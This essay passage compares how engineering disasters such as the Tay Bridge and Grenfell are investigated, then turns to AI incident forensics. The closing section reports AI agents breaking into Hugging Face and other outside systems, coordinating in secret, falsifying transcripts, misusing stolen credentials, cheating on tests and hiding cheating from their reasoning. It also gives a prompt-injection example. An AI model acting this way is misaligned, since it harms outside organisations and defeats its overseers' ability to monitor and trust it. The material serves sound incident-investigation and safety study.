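Baker, who later helped design the Forth Bridge, inspected walls, signal boxes and track ballast near the site and found too little damage to support a higher estimate of the wind pressure. The court's experts calculated that it took a pressure of about 35 pounds to topple a pier with a train on it, so if Baker was right, the wind alone could not have toppled it. Martin replies that an undamaged signal box is weak evidence about the wind's effect on a tall, slender pier, and that designers must use the speed of the gusts. He puts the gusts at 104 miles an hour at the height of the girders, against an average of 66. Because pressure rises with the square of speed, using the gust speed instead of the average multiplies the pressure by about 2.5.

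I think most engineers would side with Martin, but his higher figure makes it harder to explain how the bridge survived earlier gales. If gusts exceed the average wind speed by the same proportion in weaker gales, a force 9 wind would gust to nearly 80 miles an hour, and in the 2004 model the ties break at 68. Observers recorded force 8 or 9 in 52 readings while the bridge stood. Perhaps the wind on those days blew along the bridge, or no train was crossing at the worst moment. Otherwise, either the gusts were weaker than Martin now believes or the bridge was stronger in its first year than in its second, as Lewis and Reynolds would expect.

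### The roof of the Hartford Civic Center

Engineers also disagree about collapses that left plenty of evidence, so lost evidence can't fully explain the disputes. Early on January 18, 1978, the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, collapsed under snow a few hours after several thousand people had left a basketball game. Nobody was hurt. The roof was a space frame, a deep grid of steel bars covering about 300 by 360 feet.

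Lev Zetlin Associates, engineers for the city's investigating panel, concluded that the bars in the top of the frame had too little bracing to stop them bowing sideways, because the real connections did not hold them as the design assumed. Another firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that the design was grossly deficient but thought the bars had twisted before they bowed. Each bar was made of four steel angles arranged in a cross, a shape that resists twisting poorly. Hannskarl Bandel, who investigated for the architect's insurers, blamed a faulty weld where the scoreboard hung from the roof.

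Bowing and twisting are both failures of design, so the difference between them matters mostly to engineers. A bad weld would put the responsibility on someone other than the designers. All three investigations could examine the steel, and Bandel's, which had the clearest financial interest, reached the most divergent conclusion. That doesn't make Bandel wrong. The parties settled out of court about six years later, so no judge had to choose between the explanations.

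### The St Francis Dam

Experts agreed almost at once on why the St Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, had failed, but later engineers concluded that they had probably been wrong. The concrete dam failed on March 12, 1928, and the flood killed more than 400 people. A commission appointed by the governor of California reported within two weeks that the failure began on the west side, where the dam stood on a conglomerate that softened in water. In a persuasive demonstration, a sample of the rock fell apart in a glass of water. Most of the other official inquiries agreed with the commission.

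In an early dissent in 1928, the engineer Carl Grunsky and the geologist Bailey Willis argued that the east side had given way first, because the schist there was part of an old landslide. They also reinterpreted one of the few instrument records, from a gauge on the dam that showed the reservoir falling by a few inches in the last hour before the collapse. A leak large enough to cause that drop would have sent a flood down the canyon, and nobody had reported one. Grunsky thought the dam had instead tilted upwards, raising the gauge with it.

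In the 1990s the engineering geologist J. David Rogers reached a similar conclusion with modern methods. He argued that the old landslide had moved again and that water pressure underneath had helped lift the dam. William Mulholland, the city's chief engineer, had also raised the dam during construction without widening its base. Most of the drains that relieved the water pressure were under the central section, which was still standing the morning after the collapse.

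The commission lacked time and theory more than evidence. Engineers in 1928 knew about uplift but disagreed over how much to allow for it, and few could recognise an ancient landslide. The soft rock, by contrast, was a real and obvious defect. A quick finding against the site also suited people who wanted to build other dams, because the commission could add that the accepted theory of gravity dams was not in doubt.

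### What keeps an argument going

The cause of the Tay Bridge collapse stayed disputed because nobody looked for fatigue until the broken parts were gone. In 1880 the court blamed the weakness of the lugs on bad casting, because engineers did not yet understand how a hole concentrates stress. An English summary of August Wöhler's fatigue experiments on railway axles had appeared in 1867, but nobody raised fatigue at the inquiry. Many of the cast-iron exhibits were lost in the London Blitz of 1940, and Kirkaldy's own samples appear to have left his museum the same year to help the war effort. A metallurgist today could probably tell from one broken lug whether it had been cracking for months.

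The court could have left more evidence for later investigators. The Open University's *Questions remain and myths persist* points out that nobody surveyed the piers that fell into the river, although some columns had fallen west, into the wind. No sketches of the fracture surfaces survive either.

The two schools are also partly answering different questions. Martin and MacLeod ask whether the gale could have brought the bridge down without any cracks, and their model suggests that it could. Lewis and Reynolds ask whether the bridge was failing anyway, and the workmen's evidence suggests that it was. Both can be true. Martin concedes in *Wind Theory* that fatigue or a derailment could have contributed, but says the collapse can be explained without them. When one cause is sufficient, evidence for another can't rule it out, so the dispute can continue indefinitely.

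The disputants care about the answer, and not only for money. Bouch stood to lose his reputation and the contract for the Forth Bridge, and the modern disputants have spent years on their theories. Martin and Shiels (2026), in *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879*, describe the challenges to the established explanation as "rebutted comprehensively", which is a strong verdict given that Martin wrote the rebuttals. I lean toward their explanation over Lewis and Reynolds's, mainly because the design was so weak against wind, but the published calculations don't exclude a substantial contribution from fatigue.

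### Rules without a settled cause

The Board of Trade could set a wind pressure for railway bridges without settling this dispute. The same part of the bridge fails under both theories, so the rule was a good one either way. Bracing strong enough for a gale is also under less stress when a train passes, which makes it less likely to crack. Drilled bolt holes and a wider base would also have helped in both cases.

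The two explanations lead to only some of the same precautions, though. If wind alone caused the collapse, a sheltered bridge of the same design was fairly safe, and a strengthened one needed no special attention. If cracks were growing, owners also had to keep looking for them, in calm places as well as windy ones. A rule about wind gives nobody a reason to look for cracks, although the Open University suggests that even in 1879 someone could have found hairline cracks by rubbing chalk on the lugs.

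The lessons from the St Francis Dam divide in the same way. The coroner's jury recommended that no one person should have sole judgment over a great dam, and in 1929 California put dams under state supervision, including the city-owned ones that had been exempt. Independent review was useful whichever side of the dam failed first. But an engineer who took only the specific lesson, to avoid soft conglomerate, could still have built a dam on a landslide.

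When the rival causes involve different parts, a remedy for the wrong one may do nothing. For example, the modifications to the Comet after the Elba crash did not prevent a second crash. General rules about who checks a design are much more likely to remain useful after a mistaken diagnosis than specific rules about what to fix.

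## How often do public inquiries lead to change?

The collapses at Quebec, the Tay Bridge and Ronan Point all led to new rules, but engineers remember them partly for that reason, so we can't use them to judge how often inquiries lead to change. Social scientists have asked how often inquiries into floods and hospitals, as well as buildings, change anything, and many doubt that they achieve much.

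### The case against inquiries

Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin, who study how governments handle crises, see inquiries as theatres of blame. After a disaster, ministers, agencies and companies all have reasons to blame each other, and public hearings give them a place to do so. An official who admits that a procedure was confusing may help others learn, but may also lose their job.

Ashforth and Gephart, two sociological critics, see public inquiries as ceremonies that restore faith in existing institutions. A judge hearing evidence in public shows that the authorities take the disaster seriously, even if nothing changes afterwards.

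Other critics argue that inquiries write an official story. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 works from seven fields, including several on this point. Among these, Brown argues that inquiry reports give a single, coherent account of events that the same reports admit were complex and uncertain. Boudes and Laroche add that even a chronology depends on where the writer starts. An account of the Fern Hollow collapse would mostly concern the city if it began with the first repair recommendation in 2005, but mostly the engineers if it began with the plans that failed to mark the legs as fracture-critical.

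Political scientists tend to stress that appointing an inquiry lets a government look decisive while it postpones any decision. By the time the report appears, others may have fixed the problem or forgotten it. Parker and Dekker wrote in 2008 that most reports end up in the dustbin. But a government also gives up control when it appoints an independent chair, and Stutz, another author in the review, doubts that ministers can bury an issue if the hearings are leading the news.

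A government can appoint an inquiry for cynical reasons and still get useful recommendations from it. Researchers therefore have to look at what happened after an inquiry to find out whether anyone learned from it.

### Stark's four cases

The political scientist Alastair Stark argues that the sceptics have rarely done this. He says they have relied on old anecdotes, secondary sources and case studies of single inquiries, and that few have interviewed the people involved. He compared four inquiries in four countries. Each country later faced a crisis like the one investigated, so he could see how the reforms worked under pressure.

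| Crisis and inquiry | Main change | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS outbreak, Ontario, 2003: SARS Commission | Better surveillance of infectious disease | H1N1 pandemic, 2009 |
| Summer floods, UK, 2007: Pitt Review | A joint flood forecasting centre | Winter floods, 2013–14 |
| Black Saturday bushfires, Victoria, 2009: royal commission | Clearer, more local warnings | Wye River fire, 2015 |
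| Canterbury earthquakes, New Zealand, 2010–11: royal commission | A standard way to inspect damaged buildings | Wellington earthquakes, 2013 and 2016 |

Stark conducted 100 interviews with inquiry staff, ministers, officials, emergency workers and outside experts. He counted a lesson as learned only if interviewees linked the inquiry to a change in people's thinking, and that change to a new policy. He also looked for documents that supported their claims.

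He found many practical improvements in all four cases. During the SARS outbreak, Ontario's health officials tracked patients with coloured notes on a wall, but by 2009 they had far better laboratories and data. In Britain, the Pitt Review led the Environment Agency and the Met Office, the national weather service, to forecast floods in a joint centre. One official doubted that they would have done this if each had only reviewed its own performance. Before one of the 2013–14 floods, the centre warned of a storm that had not yet formed. In Victoria, the Wye River fire destroyed 116 houses, but everyone got out alive. In Wellington, inspectors used the new forms and field guides to check damaged buildings after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in 2016, and a city official called the improvement dramatic.

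This evidence is enough to refute the claim that inquiries never teach anything, but it is weaker on how often they do. Stark chose cases in which the reform process had already finished, which probably excluded inquiries that governments ignored. Only about 15 of his interviewees were independent experts, and officials who carried out a reform have a reason to praise it. The later crises also differed from the earlier ones, so a lower death toll may be partly due to a milder fire or flood. Stark acknowledges that four inquiries into crises can't settle the question for inquiries in general.

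Stark also found that nearly all the lessons corrected methods but left goals alone, which is closer to the sceptics' view. Organisation theorists call this single-loop learning, and they distinguish it from double-loop learning, which questions the goals too. Victoria's decision to put saving lives ahead of its other firefighting goals was one of only two clear exceptions. After a bridge collapse, a single-loop lesson would be to tell inspectors to clean off rust before measuring, while a double-loop lesson would be to ask whether a city should own more bridges than it can afford to maintain. Inquiry staff told Stark they preferred practical recommendations because officials found them harder to shelve. The Pitt Review costed its recommendations and supplied a guide to implementing them.

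### Counting recommendations

In *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted 68 British inquiries since 1990, which had produced more than 2,600 recommendations and cost over £639 million. Only six had received dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee. The inquiry into a 1987 fire at King's Cross Underground station had recommended better radio links between transport and emergency workers, but the inquest into the London bombings of July 7, 2005 noted that nobody had provided them.

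Inquiries have since become more common and more expensive. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) reports that 63 were launched in the 20 years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous 20 years. The average cost rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following decade. In December 2025 a record 27 were under way.

The most direct figure on whether inquiries lead to change comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined how a hospital responded to concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse later convicted of harming babies there. According to McKee and colleagues, it reviewed 29 inquiries held since 1994 and found that authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or a little over a fifth. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* describes these as recommendations about the National Health Service, so the proportion may differ for inquiries into buildings.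 The inquiry's final report, presented to Parliament in September 2026, repeated a House of Lords committee's verdict that the failure to implement recommendations is "inexcusable".

A low adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean that an inquiry failed. Suppose an inquiry into a collapse recommends banning the faulty joint and makes 19 other recommendations about training and paperwork. A government that adopts the ban and three others has an adoption rate of 20%. If it adopts everything except the ban, the rate is 95%, but the hazard remains. Some recommendations are also impractical. Goodwin and colleagues cite later work by Stark showing that reforms failed when inquiries ignored what local services could deliver.

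Counting repeat disasters has a different problem, because disasters are rare. Shepheard credits the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in 1988, with changing how the offshore industry operates, and notes that no similar accident has followed. If such disasters strike independently at a steady average rate, the chance of none in T years is:

P = e^(−T/m)

If disasters like Piper Alpha happened at random, once every 30 years on average without any reform, the chance of 30 years without one would be e^(−1), or about 37%. The absence of a second Piper Alpha is therefore weak evidence by itself that reform worked. The changes that regulators and companies made to their working practices are better evidence, because we can examine how each change would interrupt a fire.

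In 2024, the Lords committee argued that failure to act on inquiries had allowed disasters to recur. It concluded that acting on the 2001 inquiry into children's deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary might have prevented some of the deaths at Mid Staffordshire hospitals that a later inquiry investigated.

Inquiries lead to so little change partly because British governments have no duty to carry out their recommendations, and most inquiries close once they have reported. Sir Brian Langstaff kept his inquiry into infected blood open after its final report to monitor the government's response, which he could do only because his terms of reference covered it. Victoria appointed a separate monitor after its bushfire inquiry, an approach other governments could copy more easily.

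Goodwin and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't thoroughly understand how inquiries bring about change, either nationally or locally. They also found little work on inquiries without legal powers, or on why ministers later convert some of these into statutory ones. They think the most important gap is in research on what happens inside inquiries and how participants experience them. Most published criticism comes from people who have only read the reports, and the reviewers found just two studies that began to fill this gap.

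Walshe, whose work they review, criticises inquiry reports for almost never using theory, even though generalising from one case requires it. Structural inquiries can generalise from the laws of mechanics, as the Quebec commissioners did, but no equally reliable law explains why managers ignore warnings.

### Grenfell Tower

Shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fire started in the kitchen of a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower, a block in west London. It spread rapidly up the outside of the building and killed 72 people.

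In 2009 six people died in an earlier fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, and in 2013 the coroner asked the government to clarify its guidance on how fire spreads over outside walls. The Lords committee concluded that acting on the inquest's findings might have prevented the Grenfell fire. The timing makes this plausible, since builders put up the Grenfell cladding in a refurbishment that ended in 2016. But clearer guidance might not have been enough, because a designer who followed it could still have relied on a false claim about a panel. The Journal's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* cites the public inquiry's finding of "systematic dishonesty" among firms that made and sold the combustible products.

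The Prime Minister, Theresa May, ordered the inquiry the day after the fire. Its first report, published in October 2019 (The Week, *A timeline of Grenfell*), found that the cladding broke the building regulations and was the principal reason the fire spread so fast. In 2018, the government had banned combustible cladding on new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. As with the Silver Bridge, the rule came before the official finding, probably because the danger of the cladding was obvious within days.

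It took much longer to work out why so many organisations had allowed the cladding onto the building. The inquiry held almost 400 days of public hearings and published its final report on September 4, 2024, more than seven years after the fire. By then the country had had five prime ministers and the sponsoring department seven secretaries of state. The report found that governments and the building industry had failed for decades to act on the dangers of flammable materials on tall buildings. The Quebec commissioners reported in less than six months, but they mostly had to explain one chord and the decisions of a few engineers.

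The inquiry also recommended that the government publish a record of inquiry recommendations and its response to them. In December 2025 McKee and colleagues found that the government's web page was still incomplete, with detailed trackers for only four inquiries. One of these is the Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), which lists each recommendation, who is responsible for it and whether the government accepted it fully or in principle. The Cabinet Office last updated it on October 13, 2026. The government also publishes regular progress reports, including the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026), issued in May.

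Many older buildings still have dangerous cladding. A government announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), reported that more than 470 further buildings had completed repairs since ministers published a plan to speed up the work. On October 14, 2026, the government introduced a bill that would legally require building owners to find and fix unsafe cladding, with penalties of up to £500,000 for those who ignore a tribunal's order. The government expects every affected building over 11 metres to have been repaired, or to have a completion date, by the end of 2029.

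Nobody has yet stood trial over the fire. In September 2026 police sent prosecutors files on 20 companies and organisations and 54 people, and prosecutors plan to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary in June 2027. The police hold more than 27,000 exhibits, and specialists are building scale replicas of parts of the tower, at a cost of £2 million, in case the evidence goes to court. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Statement from MHCLG Secretary of State* confirmed that one of the files concerns the ministry itself. The ministry is therefore reporting on the progress of reforms while prosecutors consider its own part in the disaster. According to The Week, the ministry is immune from prosecution, unlike the local council. Even so, its position recalls Yolland's on the Tay Bridge court, and independent monitoring would be more convincing.

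### Finding fault and finding causes

A British public inquiry can't rule on civil or criminal liability, but it can hardly explain a disaster without criticising someone. Salter described inquiries as "trials in disguise". Witnesses may face cross-examination without the protections a defendant would have in court. Judges or former judges have led 64% of British inquiries launched since 1990, and McKee and colleagues note that judge-led inquiries can become more adversarial. Lawyers are also trained to ask what each person did, so they may miss pressures that affected everyone.

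Bereaved families often campaign for an inquiry because nobody has answered for the deaths. An investigation that refused to discuss responsibility would fail them. It might also miss causes, because a manufacturer's dishonesty is both a fault and part of the explanation. After the Tay Bridge collapse, The Spectator argued that contractors take more care if a report might name them, and that argument still has some force.

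No-liability investigations try to resolve this by leaving punishment to the courts. By law, the Dutch Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones or limit their consequences. It can compel people to cooperate, and it held no public hearings when it investigated the Covid-19 pandemic. American law bars the use of NTSB and NIST reports in lawsuits for damages. Canada divided the work differently after contaminated water caused an E. coli outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000. The first part of the inquiry examined the outbreak and who was to blame, and the second examined how to protect drinking water.

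These arrangements reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The NTSB's Fern Hollow report publicly blamed the City of Pittsburgh, and a lawyer who can't use the report can still call the same engineers as witnesses. Witnesses can be promised more protection where investigators most need candour. In 2020 the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use Grenfell witnesses' own oral evidence against them, after lawyers for some witnesses warned that their clients might otherwise refuse to answer questions. The inquiry got its testimony, but many families resented the promise.

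Hong Kong is pursuing reforms and prosecutions at the same time after a fire at the Wang Fuk Court housing estate in November 2025. *Tai Po fire reform progress reviewed* (2026), a government announcement, reported a year later that officials had fully implemented 29 items from an independent committee's report. By then, police and anti-corruption investigators had brought 25 charges, including manslaughter, against seven people and two companies. The government was assessing its own progress, and it is too early to judge the reforms, but the case suggests that prosecutors don't always have to wait years for an inquiry to finish.

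### The Hillsborough Law

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and other investigations, and officials who intentionally withheld information could be prosecuted. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd, as an independent panel confirmed in 2012. The bill would also give bereaved families legal aid at inquests involving public authorities, whatever their income.

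The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026, after a dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services. The government agreed to include them, with a secure process for sensitive information. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but the Lords did not give it a second reading until September 1, and then began examining it in committee. *Hillsborough Law*, a briefing by the law firm Weightmans, predicted final approval in late 2026 or early 2027. The bill was still before Parliament on October 29, when *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, argued that it was getting too little attention.

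The bill would probably help inquiries most by making it easier to get documents. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, partly because it and the Metropolitan Police disagreed over what to disclose. Criminal penalties are less likely to make a frightened witness reflect honestly on a bad decision. They could encourage defensive habits, which Warner found among social workers after repeated inquiries into killings by people with mental health problems. The bill limits this danger by punishing deliberate concealment rather than honest mistakes, but a worried official may not trust that distinction.

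According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the duty could also bind private companies working under contract to public authorities, and people with health and safety responsibilities connected to an incident. The bill's explanatory notes give the example of a company that supplies a public body with software whose defects seriously harm members of the public.

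## What evidence does a failed AI system leave, and who can examine it?

An inquiry into harm from software would have no fracture surface to examine, because a program doesn't crack or wear out. The copy that caused an accident may be identical to copies that have run safely for years. The only difference may be what was in the computer's memory at the time of the accident, and that disappears when someone switches the machine off.

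Toyota ran into this problem after many drivers complained that their cars had sped up by themselves. The company recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how much air the engine gets and therefore its power. In 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in NASA engineers, who studied the software's more than 280,000 lines of code and tested cars and components. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents. They added that this did not clear the system, because nobody could prove one so complex free of faults. NHTSA blamed trapped and sticking pedals, and drivers who had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

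In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury came to a different conclusion about one car, a 2005 Camry. Its driver, Jean Bookout, had lost control while leaving a highway in 2007, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had spent many months studying the source code in a guarded room. He told the jury that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, disabling several safeguards and leaving the throttle open. He also testified that the car's main memory lacked the error checking that NASA had believed it had. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

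The two findings conflict less than they seem to. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused runaway cars and found none. Barr argued that the software could have done it, and a civil jury has to decide only what is more likely than not. Neither could examine what was in the memory of Bookout's car when it crashed. Investigators understood how the software worked and could run it with a deliberate fault, but they had no trace of the original failure. Similarly, RAE had tested a mechanism for the loss of the Naples Comet but had no wreckage.

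Toyota's programmers had designed their code, so Barr could point to one variable and explain what would happen if it changed. Nobody can do that with most of the weights in a learned system, but learned systems often leave far more records than a car does.

### Records that last and records that don't

Many recent systems are agents, which carry out tasks by running code, filling in web forms or taking other actions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts the evidence agents leave into nine layers, ranked by how quickly it disappears. The table groups these layers into fewer rows and adds the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

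| Evidence | How long it lasts | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor memory during a request | Often gone before the next request | The internal state behind one answer |
| The full input, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Gone after the request unless someone logs it | Whether a false document or planted instruction misled the system |
| Transcript of outputs and actions | As long as the operator stores it | What the system did, and in what order |
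| Chain of thought | As long as the transcript, where the developer keeps it | The plan or belief the system wrote down before acting |
| Stored documents and agent memory | Lasts, but keeps changing | What the system could look up |
| Settings of the environment: tools, permissions, scoring | Until someone updates them | Whether the task was possible and what the system could reach |
| Weights | As long as the developer keeps a copy | How that version behaves in new tests |
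| Training data and rewards | As long as the developer keeps them | Whether training taught the behaviour |

Investigators of an AI incident should collect short-lived evidence first, as they would at a collapsed bridge. But they can usually do this only if someone switched on recording before the incident. With current tools, an investigator who arrives an hour later has almost no chance of recovering what was in the processor's memory.

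Stored transcripts can show that something went wrong weeks or months after it happened. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic began reviewing stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests because its competitor OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in three cases its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

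A chain of thought is more informative than a list of actions, but also less reliable. It can contain the reason for an action in plain English, unlike the wreckage of a collapsed structure. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But training can change what a model writes in its chain of thought. Researchers led by Bowen Baker found in 2025 that penalising a model heavily for writing about cheating can teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before relying on its chain of thought.

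### Which causes to look for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from methods for investigating human error in aviation and divides the causes of an incident into three types. System factors include the training data, the training method and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. These errors are closest to the harm, so they resemble what structural investigators call the immediate cause, while many root causes lie in the system or its context.

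Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and then emails a customer's data to a stranger. The cognitive error is treating the page's text as an order. The page itself is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such text is a system factor. Each needs a different remedy and different evidence. Investigators need the activity log to find the page, technical documentation to assess the developer's filtering, and information about the email tool to learn why it could send the data.

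System factors are the hardest to establish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The company had the weights, the data and a record of its changes, but wrote only that several changes that looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. By contrast, when xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up claims about South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A system prompt is a short text that people can read and restore to its earlier version, so the fault could be found by inspection, much as a substandard plate can.

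### Three levels of access

In most collapses, the wreckage lies in public view or on land that officials can enter. An AI developer usually holds the equivalent evidence on its own computers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore classify investigations by what the investigator can reach:

- White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Usually only the developer has it.
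- Grey-box access covers the records of a system in use, such as logs, prompts and tool settings. A company that builds a service on someone else's model typically has this.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator often starts here.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer finds poisoned examples in the training data and can be fairly confident that they caused the behaviour. The firm can show that the documents the assistant retrieved don't reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the advice was harmful but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs, and the developer has since updated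 the model.

Model updates are a serious problem for outside investigators, because a regulator who queries a commercial model under the same name two months later may be testing a different version. Kirkaldy could at least test iron from the Tay Bridge itself, though the fall may have damaged it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it, but there is no standard way to do this. They also acknowledge that nobody has tried their workflow on a range of real investigations.

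The evidence that lasts longest, including the weights and training data, is often the most useful for explaining why an AI system behaved badly, but the people the system harmed are the least likely to have access to it. They can get the short-lived evidence more easily, but only if they happened to record it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Afterwards OpenAI let outsiders examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent staff members Hjalmar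 Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

On July 29 they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, what reasoning they wrote, whether they hid their actions, whether they cooperated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

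The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was poorly suited to learning how the episode had started, because the search might miss agents that only passed on ideas. When the team pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. After removing duplicates, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, all with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

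To check how complete the records were, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can support such a figure. If the set had lacked the authors of 3% of the messages, the chance of tracing all 100 would have been:

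0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But this check can't find an agent that communicated only elsewhere, and many transcripts had gaps or ended early. METR estimated that it had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out other falsified records.

OpenAI had also destroyed some earlier evidence, apparently by accident. In early July, while dealing with an outage and a security problem, it replaced the system on which agents had been leaving messages, which erased the existing messages. Replacing the system was sensible, as was the salvage crews' decision at Point Pleasant to cut up steel to reopen the river, but it left METR unable to read messages from the first ten days of the agreed period, which began on June 26. For those days METR saw only one transcript, which OpenAI supplied at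 METR's request.

### A suspect among the investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged only one million tokens, the set would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators instead used groups of AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records and pick out passages for people to read. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free but did not pay METR for its work.

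GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95%. METR found that the analysis agents made errors that took a long time to notice, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and described its action misleadingly, but the analysis did not plainly call this malicious or deceptive. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

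METR thinks the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without AI help, which seems right given the volume of material. But that doesn't mean the helper had to be a model involved in the incident. Repeating the key searches with models from other developers would have been a useful check, since those models would be less likely to share the same blind spots. Engineering investigators can have two laboratories test separate pieces of the same steel for a similar reason.

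Despite these limits, the records revealed a mistake by the agents that nobody could have seen from the attack alone. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. (The test's creators estimated that this was true of roughly 30–40% of tasks.) The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. This belief appeared in their chain of thought, and OpenAI's configuration showed that the company had not used such a checker. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

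In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the false belief was a cognitive error, and the impossible tasks and shared infrastructure were contextual factors. The investigators could say much less about system factors. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why so many joined in. That is a plausible root cause, but the agreement didn't let them investigate it.

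### What a full investigation would need

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal allows for a quick, narrow inquiry first, then a full one that could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation was much closer to the quick inquiry.

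| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, training without suspect data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

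The first row is a particular loss because the main model accounted for nearly all the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it for research. This is much better than deletion, since someone could still restore and test it. But until OpenAI allows access, investigators can't run the replay experiments that might separate the effect of the model from that of the test.

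OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Because the two reports share much of their evidence, their agreement on a point adds less than agreement between two separate investigations would. OpenAI also had access to more evidence than it shared. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it described unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after July 13. METR's report covers neither because its agreed period ended on that date.

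The outside investigation added evidence about the agents' motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said in July that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR instead found that they already had a way to produce answers and wanted to make those answers look legitimate. Better protection for the solutions would therefore not have removed the main motive.

### Objections to the terms

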